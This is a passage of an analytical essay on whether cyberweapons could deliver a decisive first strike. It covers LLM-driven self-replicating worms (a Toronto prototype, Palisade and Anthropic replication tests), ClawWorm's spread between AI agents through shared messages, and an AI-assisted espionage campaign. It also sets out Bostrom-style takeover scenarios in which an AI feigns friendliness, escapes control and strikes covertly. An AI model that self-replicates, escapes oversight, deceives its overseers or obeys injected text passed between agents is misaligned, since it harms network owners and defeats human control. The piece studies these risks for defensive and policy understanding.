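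Microsoft has also tried to shorten recovery. In August 2025 it released Quick Machine Recovery, which lets it send a repair to Windows machines that can't start normally. This could have saved much of the manual work in July 2024. It would help less against an attack that wiped disks, because the attack could also remove the recovery software, and repairing Windows would not restore lost data.

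## AI-driven worms and agents, 2025 and 2026

The worms described so far carried a fixed set of ways to break into a machine, and they could not spread further once owners had closed those openings. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere described a prototype worm without this limitation. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to examine each machine it reaches and devise an attack on it. The researchers tested the prototype only on an isolated virtual network and say it has never run anywhere else.

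### The Toronto prototype

The prototype runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so it doesn't depend on an AI service that a company could cut off. The model is small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that most AI software uses. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as cameras, send their queries to that GPU. The victims' machines supply the computing power, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

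Models this small lose track of long tasks and often write faulty code, and earlier evaluations had rated them too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues compensated with a harness, software that gives the model relevant information, stores what it has found and handles routine steps. At first the model kept making errors when installing the worm on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools for the job. With those tools, the worm launched a working copy on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. The results therefore depended heavily on human engineering, and an attacker would have to build a similar harness. The researchers have withheld its details and the name of the model.

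The test network had 33 hosts, a mix of Linux servers, Windows machines and internet-connected devices. The researchers gave every host at least one weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. The hosts had no antivirus program, active firewall or monitoring software, and any host could reach any other. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help.

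| Stage | Average per run | Share of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 | 95 percent |
| Hosts taken over | 23.1 | 70 percent |
| Hosts running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62 percent |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, or 70.0 percent. Guan and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 73.8 percent of the network, because they divide by the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm had identified instead of by all 33 hosts. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats their figure. The paper does use all 33 hosts to calculate the share running a copy of the worm, 61.8 percent.

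Only 44 percent of exploitation attempts succeeded, and about two thirds of the failures came from faulty attack code rather than a mistake about what to attack. The worm retried failed attacks, often from a different copy. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 percent of the time. But after a week, the worm still hadn't taken over about ten hosts per run, so some hosts were probably much harder to take over than others.

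Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it had a document of published exploit instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those hosts. Following published instructions is easier than working out an attack from a patch, but it may be enough to catch many owners unprepared. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, while Guan and colleagues think a worm like theirs could exploit a new flaw within hours of its disclosure.

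### Breadth at the cost of speed

A worm with a fixed exploit is fast because its author worked out the whole attack in advance. Slammer needed about 57,000 random scans to find one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses. It could spread quickly even though nearly all of those scans failed, because each scan was only 404 bytes.

The Toronto worm makes hundreds of calls to its model for each target, to examine it, plan an attack and write the code, so it can't waste many attempts. But it can attack machines that have no flaw in common, so a much larger share of a network can be vulnerable to it. It also depends less on secrecy than a single-use capability does, because it can still exploit other flaws after one is patched.

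The worm reached half of the network in about five days, or roughly one new host every seven hours. NotPetya, by comparison, infected 10,000 machines at Merck in 90 seconds. A real worm might take even longer than five days. The researchers used a shared pool of GPUs to run several tests at once, but a worm that started with a single GPU might have to wait for others. In separate tests, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

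The prototype's growth was linear at first, whereas a typical worm's early infections double at regular intervals, so it is hard to say how fast it would spread through a large company. At a steady 3.3 hosts per day, it would need more than eight years to reach 10,000 machines. If it instead kept doubling at the average rate needed to go from one host to half of the 33-host test network in five days, it would need about 16 days. The test network allows only five doublings, too few to show which estimate is closer. The speed would probably depend heavily on how many GPUs the worm captured, since a copy without one adds queries but no capacity to answer them.

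The worm would speed up if its model ran faster. The table below illustrates this using the five-day result, and is not a forecast. One column assumes that running the model, known as inference, takes up all of the worm's time. The other assumes that 10 percent of the time goes to work that a faster model wouldn't shorten, such as copying files and waiting for machines to respond.

| Inference speed | Time to half the network if inference takes all the time | Time if inference takes 90 percent |
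|---|---|---|
| As tested | 5 days | 5 days |
| 10 times faster | 12 hours | 23 hours |
| 100 times faster | 1.2 hours | 13 hours |

Even in the most favourable case, the worm takes 72 minutes to reach about 17 machines. That is far slower than NotPetya, but it could be faster than people can respond. If the Toronto worm's infections doubled steadily, each infected machine would initially take about 43 hours to infect another. Defenders who were watching could probably isolate the machine in that time. They would have about 4.3 hours if inference were 10 times faster, and 26 minutes if it were 100 times faster.

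A filter that recognises the worm would give defenders more time, as in the simulations of Code Red, but writing one is harder when the attack changes from target to target. The prototype left recognisable traces on the network, partly because the researchers gave it no way to hide. They warn that an attacker could use the same model to help a worm avoid detection.

### How much real defences would slow it

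Security professionals interviewed by TechTarget took the work seriously but doubted that an attack would go as smoothly outside a laboratory. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet said that "real enterprise networks are messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that obstruct a worm. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before they release anything like the full prototype. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security presumes that some attackers are already working on such tools, though he saw no need for panic.

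Guan and colleagues agree that their network was a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They argue, however, that the missing defences limit only what they can claim about this prototype, not what later worms could do. Better models should write fewer faulty attacks, and a real attacker would try to avoid detection.

Their reply is convincing on whether such a worm is possible, because the prototype completed the whole cycle of finding a weakness, taking over a machine and launching a copy that did the same. But the reply leaves the critics' doubts about how far the worm could spread largely unanswered, because a test in which every host has a weakness is little evidence of what would happen on a network where few do. Suppose that only one host in ten had a weakness, and that the worm spent as long on each secure host as on a vulnerable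 one. The worm would then take about 50 days, instead of five, to reach half of the vulnerable hosts. It might spend even longer on secure hosts, since the model sometimes hallucinated vulnerabilities.

Other evidence shows that AI attackers can succeed on real networks. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network. They also cite an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic, in which a version of its Claude Code tool carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in for only four to six important decisions. Neither case involved a worm. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models, which a worm could not carry with it, and the spies used a service that Anthropic could monitor.

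### The weight of the model

A worm that carries its own model has far more to copy than earlier worms did. A model with nine billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 9 gigabytes and needs 12 minutes to cross a link of 100 megabits per second. In that time the same link could carry 22 million copies of Slammer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts object that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This objection is strong against a worm that uses one of the largest models, but weaker against the Toronto design, which puts a small model only on machines with GPUs.

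In 2026, Palisade Research tested whether AI models could break into vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, though both were copying an open-weight model called Qwen rather than themselves. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which needed only one GPU, also succeeded in 33 percent. Each successful copy could then attack another machine.

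In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman considered whether such a worm could run on cheap household devices. They report that a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

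The experiments were further from a working worm than that forecast might suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the model that completed the sequence, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server. It reached all eight simulated Android devices, which the researchers had deliberately left open, in four of five trials and seven in the other. On each device it reached, it installed a much smaller model rather than a copy of itself.

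Slow hardware is another obstacle. Anthropic also linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a 26-billion-parameter model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. If attacking one new box took 300 such answers, each attack would take about four and a half days, and the 15 boxes would need more than two months to double their number. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which would require faster devices or much less reasoning per new device. A worm might reduce the reasoning by reusing an attack on many identical devices.

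Anthropic's study describes a network that would grow more slowly than some conventional malware. The main threat it describes is that the network would be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, whose processors could make such a worm much faster. A month before the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year or even sooner, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

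### Worms that travel through agents and software packages

Worms can also infect AI agents. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and connect it to messaging services. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack that passes from one OpenClaw agent to another through the messages and software add-ons they share. The attack succeeded in 64.5 percent of 1,800 trials and spread through up to five agents in a row. Longer chains broke down mainly because the models reworded the text they passed on. All the tests ran on isolated private networks.

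Such an attack could spread even if each infected agent contacted only two others. If 64.5 percent of those contacts led to infection, each agent would infect 1.29 others on average, enough for an outbreak to grow. Zhang and colleagues report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw installations, which is between the numbers of machines that Witty and Slammer infected. The attack's speed would depend on how often the agents exchanged messages.

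Shai-Hulud, a conventional worm, has spread outside the laboratory. It attacked npm, the largest online registry of JavaScript code, where developers download ready-made packages to use in their own programs. The worm searched developers' machines for login credentials, and with the right credentials it could add itself to other packages the same developer maintained.

The initial outbreak began in mid-September 2025. By 23 September the worm had compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The registry then shortened the life of publishing credentials, but a modified version of the worm began spreading around 21 November. Four days later, *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre,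 reported almost 500 compromised packages.

These counts measure how much of the registry the worm reached, not how many computers, since a package may run on millions of machines or have hardly any users. Like M.E.Doc's updates, npm gave the worm a trusted route to other people's computers, but the attacker needed only developers' accounts, not control of the whole registry. When the worm returned two months after a public alert, much the same method worked again on a similar number of packages.

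### Finding new vulnerabilities

The Toronto worm uses no zero-days. Guan and colleagues note that most real attacks don't need them, because enough machines have known flaws or poor settings. An attacker who wanted to hit well-maintained machines quickly would still need new vulnerabilities, and AI models have become much better at finding them.

The best-known example is Mythos, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing's findings. According to Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*, Anthropic says its partners' rate of finding bugs rose more than tenfold. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, but the increase would be substantial even if many of the findings were false alarms.

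Few of these newly found flaws would be good enough for a large worm. The Zero Day Initiative counted only about 4 percent of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in October 2026 as "wormable", and not all of those would yield a reliable exploit.

A few good exploits used together could nevertheless widen the vulnerable population considerably. Suppose that each works on 20 percent of the machines an attacker cares about, and that these shares overlap only by chance. Five exploits would then cover

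1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 percent

of the machines, and it would take 11 to cover more than 90 percent. More would be necessary if the exploits tended to work on the same machines, as they would if they all came from one product.

Engadget suggests that attackers could adapt the Toronto worm to find new vulnerabilities as well as exploit known ones, which would make it "nearly unstoppable". Such a worm would be difficult to build soon, because the models known for finding new flaws are much too large to fit on a single captured GPU. But an attacker could use a large model to find flaws and prepare exploits, then put the exploits into an ordinary worm. The slow work would come before the attack, as it does with a flash worm's target list, and the worm could have some of the Toronto prototype's breadth without its delay.

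However, defenders have access to similar models and may find the same flaws while the attacker is still collecting them. This lowers what Axelrod and Iliev call the Persistence of each exploit, the chance that it will still work later if it isn't used now. If an attacker holds ten exploits, each with a yearly Persistence of 0.8, about eight should still work a year later, and the chance that all ten will is only 11 percent. With a Persistence of 0.5, only about five should still work. An attacker who needs many zero-days at once would therefore have to find them quickly and use them soon, especially if the victim is searching the same software.

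## Would reaching every target amount to a decisive blow?

Even if an attacker has found enough exploits and can infect nearly every vulnerable machine before defenders react, the attacker still has to turn those infections into a victory. Some writers on advanced AI think this might be possible, but several scholars of cyber conflict doubt it.

### Why a small lead might be enough

If a worm has already run its payload on almost every target by the time defenders learn of the exploit, a patch can't protect those machines, because the attacker no longer needs the exploit that the patch blocks.

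Speed also reduces the lead an attacker needs. A country that invents a better aircraft usually needs years to build enough of them, and its rivals can use that time to catch up. An attacker whose worm spreads in ten minutes only has to stay ahead long enough to prepare and release it. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests judging possible routes to world domination partly by their "breakout time". A route that takes a few hours might be open to a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligent AI, while one that takes several days might require a military coup to hold the AI that long. Another criterion is the materials a route needs. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, but cyberweapons require only a computer. A fast worm looks promising by both criteria, if AI can also prepare it quickly.

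Bostrom set out the best-known scenario of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, divides it into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing its human opponents at the start. MIRI, an institute that warns about superintelligent AI, says in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that such an AI would act secretly to avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed.

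A flash worm follows the same pattern of hidden preparation and sudden attack, but Bostrom's scenario doesn't depend on one. He lists hacking as one of six "superpowers" and sees it mainly as a way to steal money, hardware and infrastructure or to escape control. These uses fit the covert phase better than the open one. He counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a small lead over one rival wouldn't qualify.

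Mitre gives his splendid first cyber strike as an example of a "wonder weapon" that could hand a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, have had to work within complex secrecy rules, and have had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly by making up for the shortage of experts. But an attacker who relies on one decisive strike also needs to predict its effects, because they can't correct it afterwards.

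### How many targets an exploit covers

An attacker can estimate an exploit's reach by multiplying three shares:

coverage = share running the software × share the attack can reach × share without the patch.

Each share applies only to the machines that passed the previous test. Suppose that 60 percent of an opponent's important machines run the software, the attack can reach half of those, and 70 percent of the reachable ones lack the patch. Coverage is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21 percent. A zero-day raises the last share to 100 percent, but coverage only to 30 percent. To cover 95 percent of the machines, the three shares would have to average about 98.3 percent each.

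If n exploits each cover 21 percent of the machines and their failures are independent, together they cover 1 − 0.79^n of the machines. However, some barriers block every exploit. If half of the machines are disconnected from any network the attacker can use, adding exploits won't reach them. Coverage is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.58^n), where 0.58 is the chance that a given exploit fails on a reachable machine.

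| Number of exploits | Coverage if all barriers are independent | Coverage if half of the machines are disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 percent | 21 percent |
| 2 | 38 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 | 69 percent | 47 percent |
| 10 | 91 percent | 49.8 percent |
| 20 | 99 percent | 50 percent |

The first exploit gives the same result in both columns, so an attacker could not tell from a single successful attack which column applies. Ten exploits cover nearly everything in one column but only half in the other.

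Malware can sometimes reach disconnected machines. Stuxnet reached centrifuges on an isolated network, but only after its makers had tailored it to a single plant. A central distribution channel would get an attacker past firewalls, but not to machines that are never online.

The three shares will also differ between ordinary and important machines. Owners are more likely to isolate and patch the systems they most need in a war, so a national average probably overstates coverage of those systems. But some industrial equipment is old and hard to patch, and the average may understate coverage of that equipment.

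### What the remaining five can do

A strike that disables 95 of an opponent's 100 retaliatory systems could leave five nuclear missile submarines, which could still destroy dozens of cities. A summary of an interview by Luisa Rodriguez on AI and nuclear deterrence likewise concludes that a first strike that is 95 percent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. But it also describes cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to cut leaders off from their nuclear forces. A command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from a missile, but the digital networks that connect it to the weapons are still exposed.

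The phrase "95 percent effective" can describe quite different risks. If each of 100 systems has an independent 95 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 percent.

If the 100 systems fail independently, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.3 percent on each for even a 50 percent chance of disabling them all. If they share one flaw, they may fail together, and in the extreme case an attacker with a 95 percent chance of disabling one system has the same chance of disabling all of them. A country that wants to be able to retaliate is therefore better protected by a few systems that have little in common than by many identical ones.

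Mitre's strike has to stop only retaliation by cyberattack, but in one respect this is harder than disabling nuclear weapons. The victim's cyberweapons, like the attacker's, need only a computer, so retaliation doesn't depend on particular machines. A team that kept its tools on a disconnected drive could retaliate from borrowed computers, perhaps in an allied country. It might also have hidden access to the attacker's networks that the strike didn't touch. Even if the strike stopped all cyber retaliation, the victim could respond with conventional or nuclear forces.

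### Damage without conquest

Weaver and Paxson estimated in 2004 that a worst-case worm would do $50 billion of damage to the United States. The economy produced about $12 trillion that year, so the damage would have equaled about 0.4 percent of annual output, or a day and a half of production. An attack on that scale would have been a disaster for many businesses, but the country would still have had its government, territory and armed forces.

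Financial loss is an imperfect measure of military harm, however. Disabling a few command networks might cause little financial damage and still leave an army unable to coordinate. The estimate is good evidence that mass damage to ordinary computers does not amount to conquest, but much weaker evidence about an attack on carefully chosen military systems.

Some early air power theorists expected bombers to win wars by themselves, as Maschmeyer (2021) recalls in *The Subversive Trilemma*. The Second World War proved that bombers could destroy their targets, and the debate since then has mostly been about whether that destruction achieves political goals. Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that cyberattacks haven't yet been proven able even to destroy sets of targets in war.

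### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's main argument in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) is that cyber operations are a form of subversion, which works by secretly exploiting the victim's own systems. An attacker has to find a weakness in a system somebody else designed, exploit it, gain control, and keep that control long enough to produce the intended effect. If the victim notices before then, it can remove the intruder or patch the flaw. Maschmeyer points out that a bomb, by contrast, is just as destructive if the victim knows it is coming.

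He argues that this dependence on the victim's systems limits an operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after work on it begins. Intensity combines the severity of the effects with the number of targets. Control covers both the systems the attacker has entered and the consequences of interfering with them. All else being equal, improving one of these tends to worsen the other two, a tradeoff he calls the subversive trilemma. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Attacking more targets raises the chance that one of them notices, and gaining more control requires more study and testing.

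By this definition, a flash worm can be slow. If it takes a year to prepare and a second to spread, Maschmeyer would count it as taking about a year. His trilemma therefore allows for a worm that spreads before any defender can react, but it implies that the attacker needed long preparation, settled for limited effects or accepted a high risk of things going wrong.

Maschmeyer tested his theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine that he attributes to Russia-sponsored actors. This was a hard test because the attackers were skilled, knew the country well and had years to practise. The table covers four of the operations.

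| Operation | Time taken | How long the disruption lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Under 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Under 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data |

The 2016 operation took the longest, aimed for the most severe effect and produced the shortest disruption. Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of the first three operations as negligible. NotPetya reached by far the most machines, but its makers lost control of where it spread.

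The cases fit the theory, though five operations by a small number of groups can't establish a general law. The operations also differed in much more than speed, intensity and control. The 2016 attack may have ended quickly because of an error that a different team would have avoided, or because Ukraine's engineers had learned from the first attack.

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, replied in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that this method overlooks the attacks most likely to matter. He calls them "one-to-multitude" attacks, in which a single operation affects thousands of organisations. They include NotPetya and the attack on Viasat, which he notes were also the most successful cases Maschmeyer had found. He adds that past operations may look limited because governments chose to hold back. A government that feared for its survival might take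 much greater risks.

Maschmeyer answered that a larger attack isn't necessarily more useful, because the risk of losing control grows with the number of targets. He asked how an attacker could shut down the internet to hurt a rival without being hurt just as much. He also argued that an attacker who abandons restraint has less control, since more intense effects are harder to direct.

Healey's point about restraint is a good reason not to treat past operations as an upper limit on what a cyberattack can do. The risk of self-harm that Maschmeyer raises is serious for an attacker whose worm spreads at random, but less serious for one who uses a list of targets or depends less on the internet than the victim does.

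The two also disagree about technology. Healey thinks insecure internet-connected equipment will make severe, large-scale effects easier to achieve, and doubts that most defenders will be able to afford AI defences. Maschmeyer accepts that technology may change the balance between the three limits but doesn't expect it to remove them. However, the trilemma compares options for an attacker with fixed resources. Even if Maschmeyer is right, an attacker with the equivalent of thousands of extra experts might be faster, cause more damage and keep better control than any past attacker, while still facing trade-offs. The trilemma alone can't show whether such an attacker could strike a decisive blow.

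Maschmeyer (2023) draws a stronger conclusion in *A new and better quiet option?*, arguing that cyber operations can carry out only one of the three strategies of subversion he distinguishes (manipulation, erosion and overthrow), which is erosion. If he is right, they can wear an opponent down but not defeat it.

### Using the time before recovery

Owners eventually restore or replace disabled machines. In 2013, Healey described the effects of past cyberattacks as either "widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused". NotPetya came closer than most to being both widespread and persistent, but its victims still recovered.

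A temporary effect can be decisive if the attacker does something permanent before it ends. Healey gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disrupt Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in a conflict. An air force might need the radars down for only a few hours, which is much easier to achieve than destroying them or keeping them down for weeks.

But force then decides the outcome, and the cyberattack only supports it. The attacker also needs aircraft or troops ready to move, and the victim may see them gathering. Commanders who expect the radars to fail at a certain hour may lose aircraft if they don't. Maschmeyer points out that the United States never carried out Nitro Zeus, so nobody knows which of its targets it would have disabled. In the usual historical example, Israel bombed a site in Syria without losing a plane, but analysts disagree about whether it hacked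 the air defences or simply jammed them.

In a race to develop AI, an attacker might use the interval without sending troops. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the case that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research. The leader could then interfere with a rival's AI development and build an economic and eventually a military advantage.

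The value of such an interruption depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose that two rivals are equally capable and a cyberattack stops one of them completely for four weeks. If capability doubles every four months, the attacker gains a lead of about 17 percent, which would be a nuisance to the victim. If it doubles every week, the attacker ends up 16 times as capable, which might be decisive. But an AI company that lost its network for four weeks would probably keep copies of its models and most of its knowledge. An attacker would need to destroy those, or the computing equipment, to set the company back much further.

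### Spreading unseen and striking at once

An attacker could avoid having to outrun defenders by infecting machines slowly over months and then activating the payload on all of them at once. Staniford and colleagues described a version of this in 2002, a "contagion" worm that spreads only through ordinary connections. It uses one exploit against web servers and another against browsers. An infected server passes the worm to vulnerable visitors, whose computers pass it to other servers they visit.

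File-sharing networks would suit such a worm even better. Each computer both requests and provides files, so one exploit might be enough. The researchers studied traffic from November 2001, when 5,800 file-sharing computers at a large university exchanged data with about nine million other addresses. A worm that started on all 5,800 and infected every machine they contacted would have reached those nine million within the month. Infected machines elsewhere would have spread it too, which helps explain the paper's estimate of a possible total of more than ten million.

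The estimate assumes that one exploit works on all these machines, and it counts each address as one computer, which is only roughly true. The machines are numerous, but they belong to home users sharing music. Disabling them would not disarm a country, although they may give an attacker a powerful tool for flooding websites.

Once the worm is in place, the final strike can be almost instantaneous. The attacker can set a date in advance, as Code Red's author did, or send a command that the copies pass on to one another. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm with a million copies and found that by the time the worm had infected 95 percent of its targets, each copy had a record of four others on average. If every copy passed a command to three new ones, and each step took a tenth of a second, the command could reach about a million machines in a dozen steps, or little more than a second.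 It would take somewhat longer in practice because some copies would contact the same machines.

At that point, the defender's reaction time hardly matters, but the attack can still fail if someone finds the worm first. The risk of discovery grows quickly with the number of infected machines. Suppose that each machine has the same independent probability of exposing the worm during the months of waiting. For the attacker to have an even chance of staying hidden on nine million machines, that probability must be below about one in 13 million. On 100 machines, it can be as high as one in 145. An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet after it had spread far beyond its target.

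Discovering a worm doesn't always lead to its removal. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, attacked a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Defenders noticed it quickly, yet it infected millions of machines and remained on many of them for years. Infected machines checked a changing list of web domains for instructions, and a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked many of those domains before the worm's operators could use them. The operators installed spam software and fake antivirus programs on some machines, but no large attack is known to have followed. Conficker was too easy to detect to count as a hidden worm, but it shows that an attacker can keep control of many machines after discovery, although these will mostly be poorly maintained ones.

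Volt Typhoon's hacking is closer to what a state preparing for war might do. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government links to China. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or conflict. China has denied involvement. The group used stolen logins and tools already on the machines, and did not rely on a worm.

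The case supports both sides. Five years is more than enough time to prepare a simultaneous strike, and the attackers could get that far without defenders being slow to react. But the agencies found at least part of the access before the group used it. Nobody has publicly established how much access remained undiscovered, or whether the attackers could have used it to cause lasting damage.

Attackers with hidden access also have a reason not to strike, because striking could end the intelligence they collect. Russian spies used the software company SolarWinds to gain access to 18,000 organisations, and exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey imagines the spies restarting every infected system at once after a speech by President Putin, as a warning to the United States. Maschmeyer questions whether the warning would have been worth the loss of so much intelligence. Hidden access is also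 of limited use for threats, because a demonstration that convinces the victim will also help the victim look for the intruder.

### The premises in dispute

Both sides could accept that a worm may spread faster than human defenders can react, but a central dispute is whether an attacker could be confident enough to risk everything on one strike. In MIRI's scenario, a superintelligence would wait until it was confident of success. The guests in Rodriguez's interview argue that near-certainty is extremely hard to reach, even with AI, because nobody can test a full strike on the real target. A very capable AI might rehearse on copies of the target's software, but the copies would leave out whatever the attacker didn't know about. Waiting to learn more would give the target more time to discover the preparations.

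They also disagree about how far superior skill turns into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent AI's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's. Similarly, an attacker might be far better than anyone else at breaking into computers and still be unable to govern a country or stop its army. Mitre himself notes that in military history, being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

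The third disputed premise is that the victim will stay as vulnerable as it is today. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country can survive an attack and continue. They take the idea from the Cold War, when each superpower had less reason to strike first if the other could absorb the blow and respond. Offline backups, spare equipment and independent communications would shorten the outage and leave more systems working, though they would not slow a worm. The attacker would then have to do more in less time, with less confidence that one strike would be enough.
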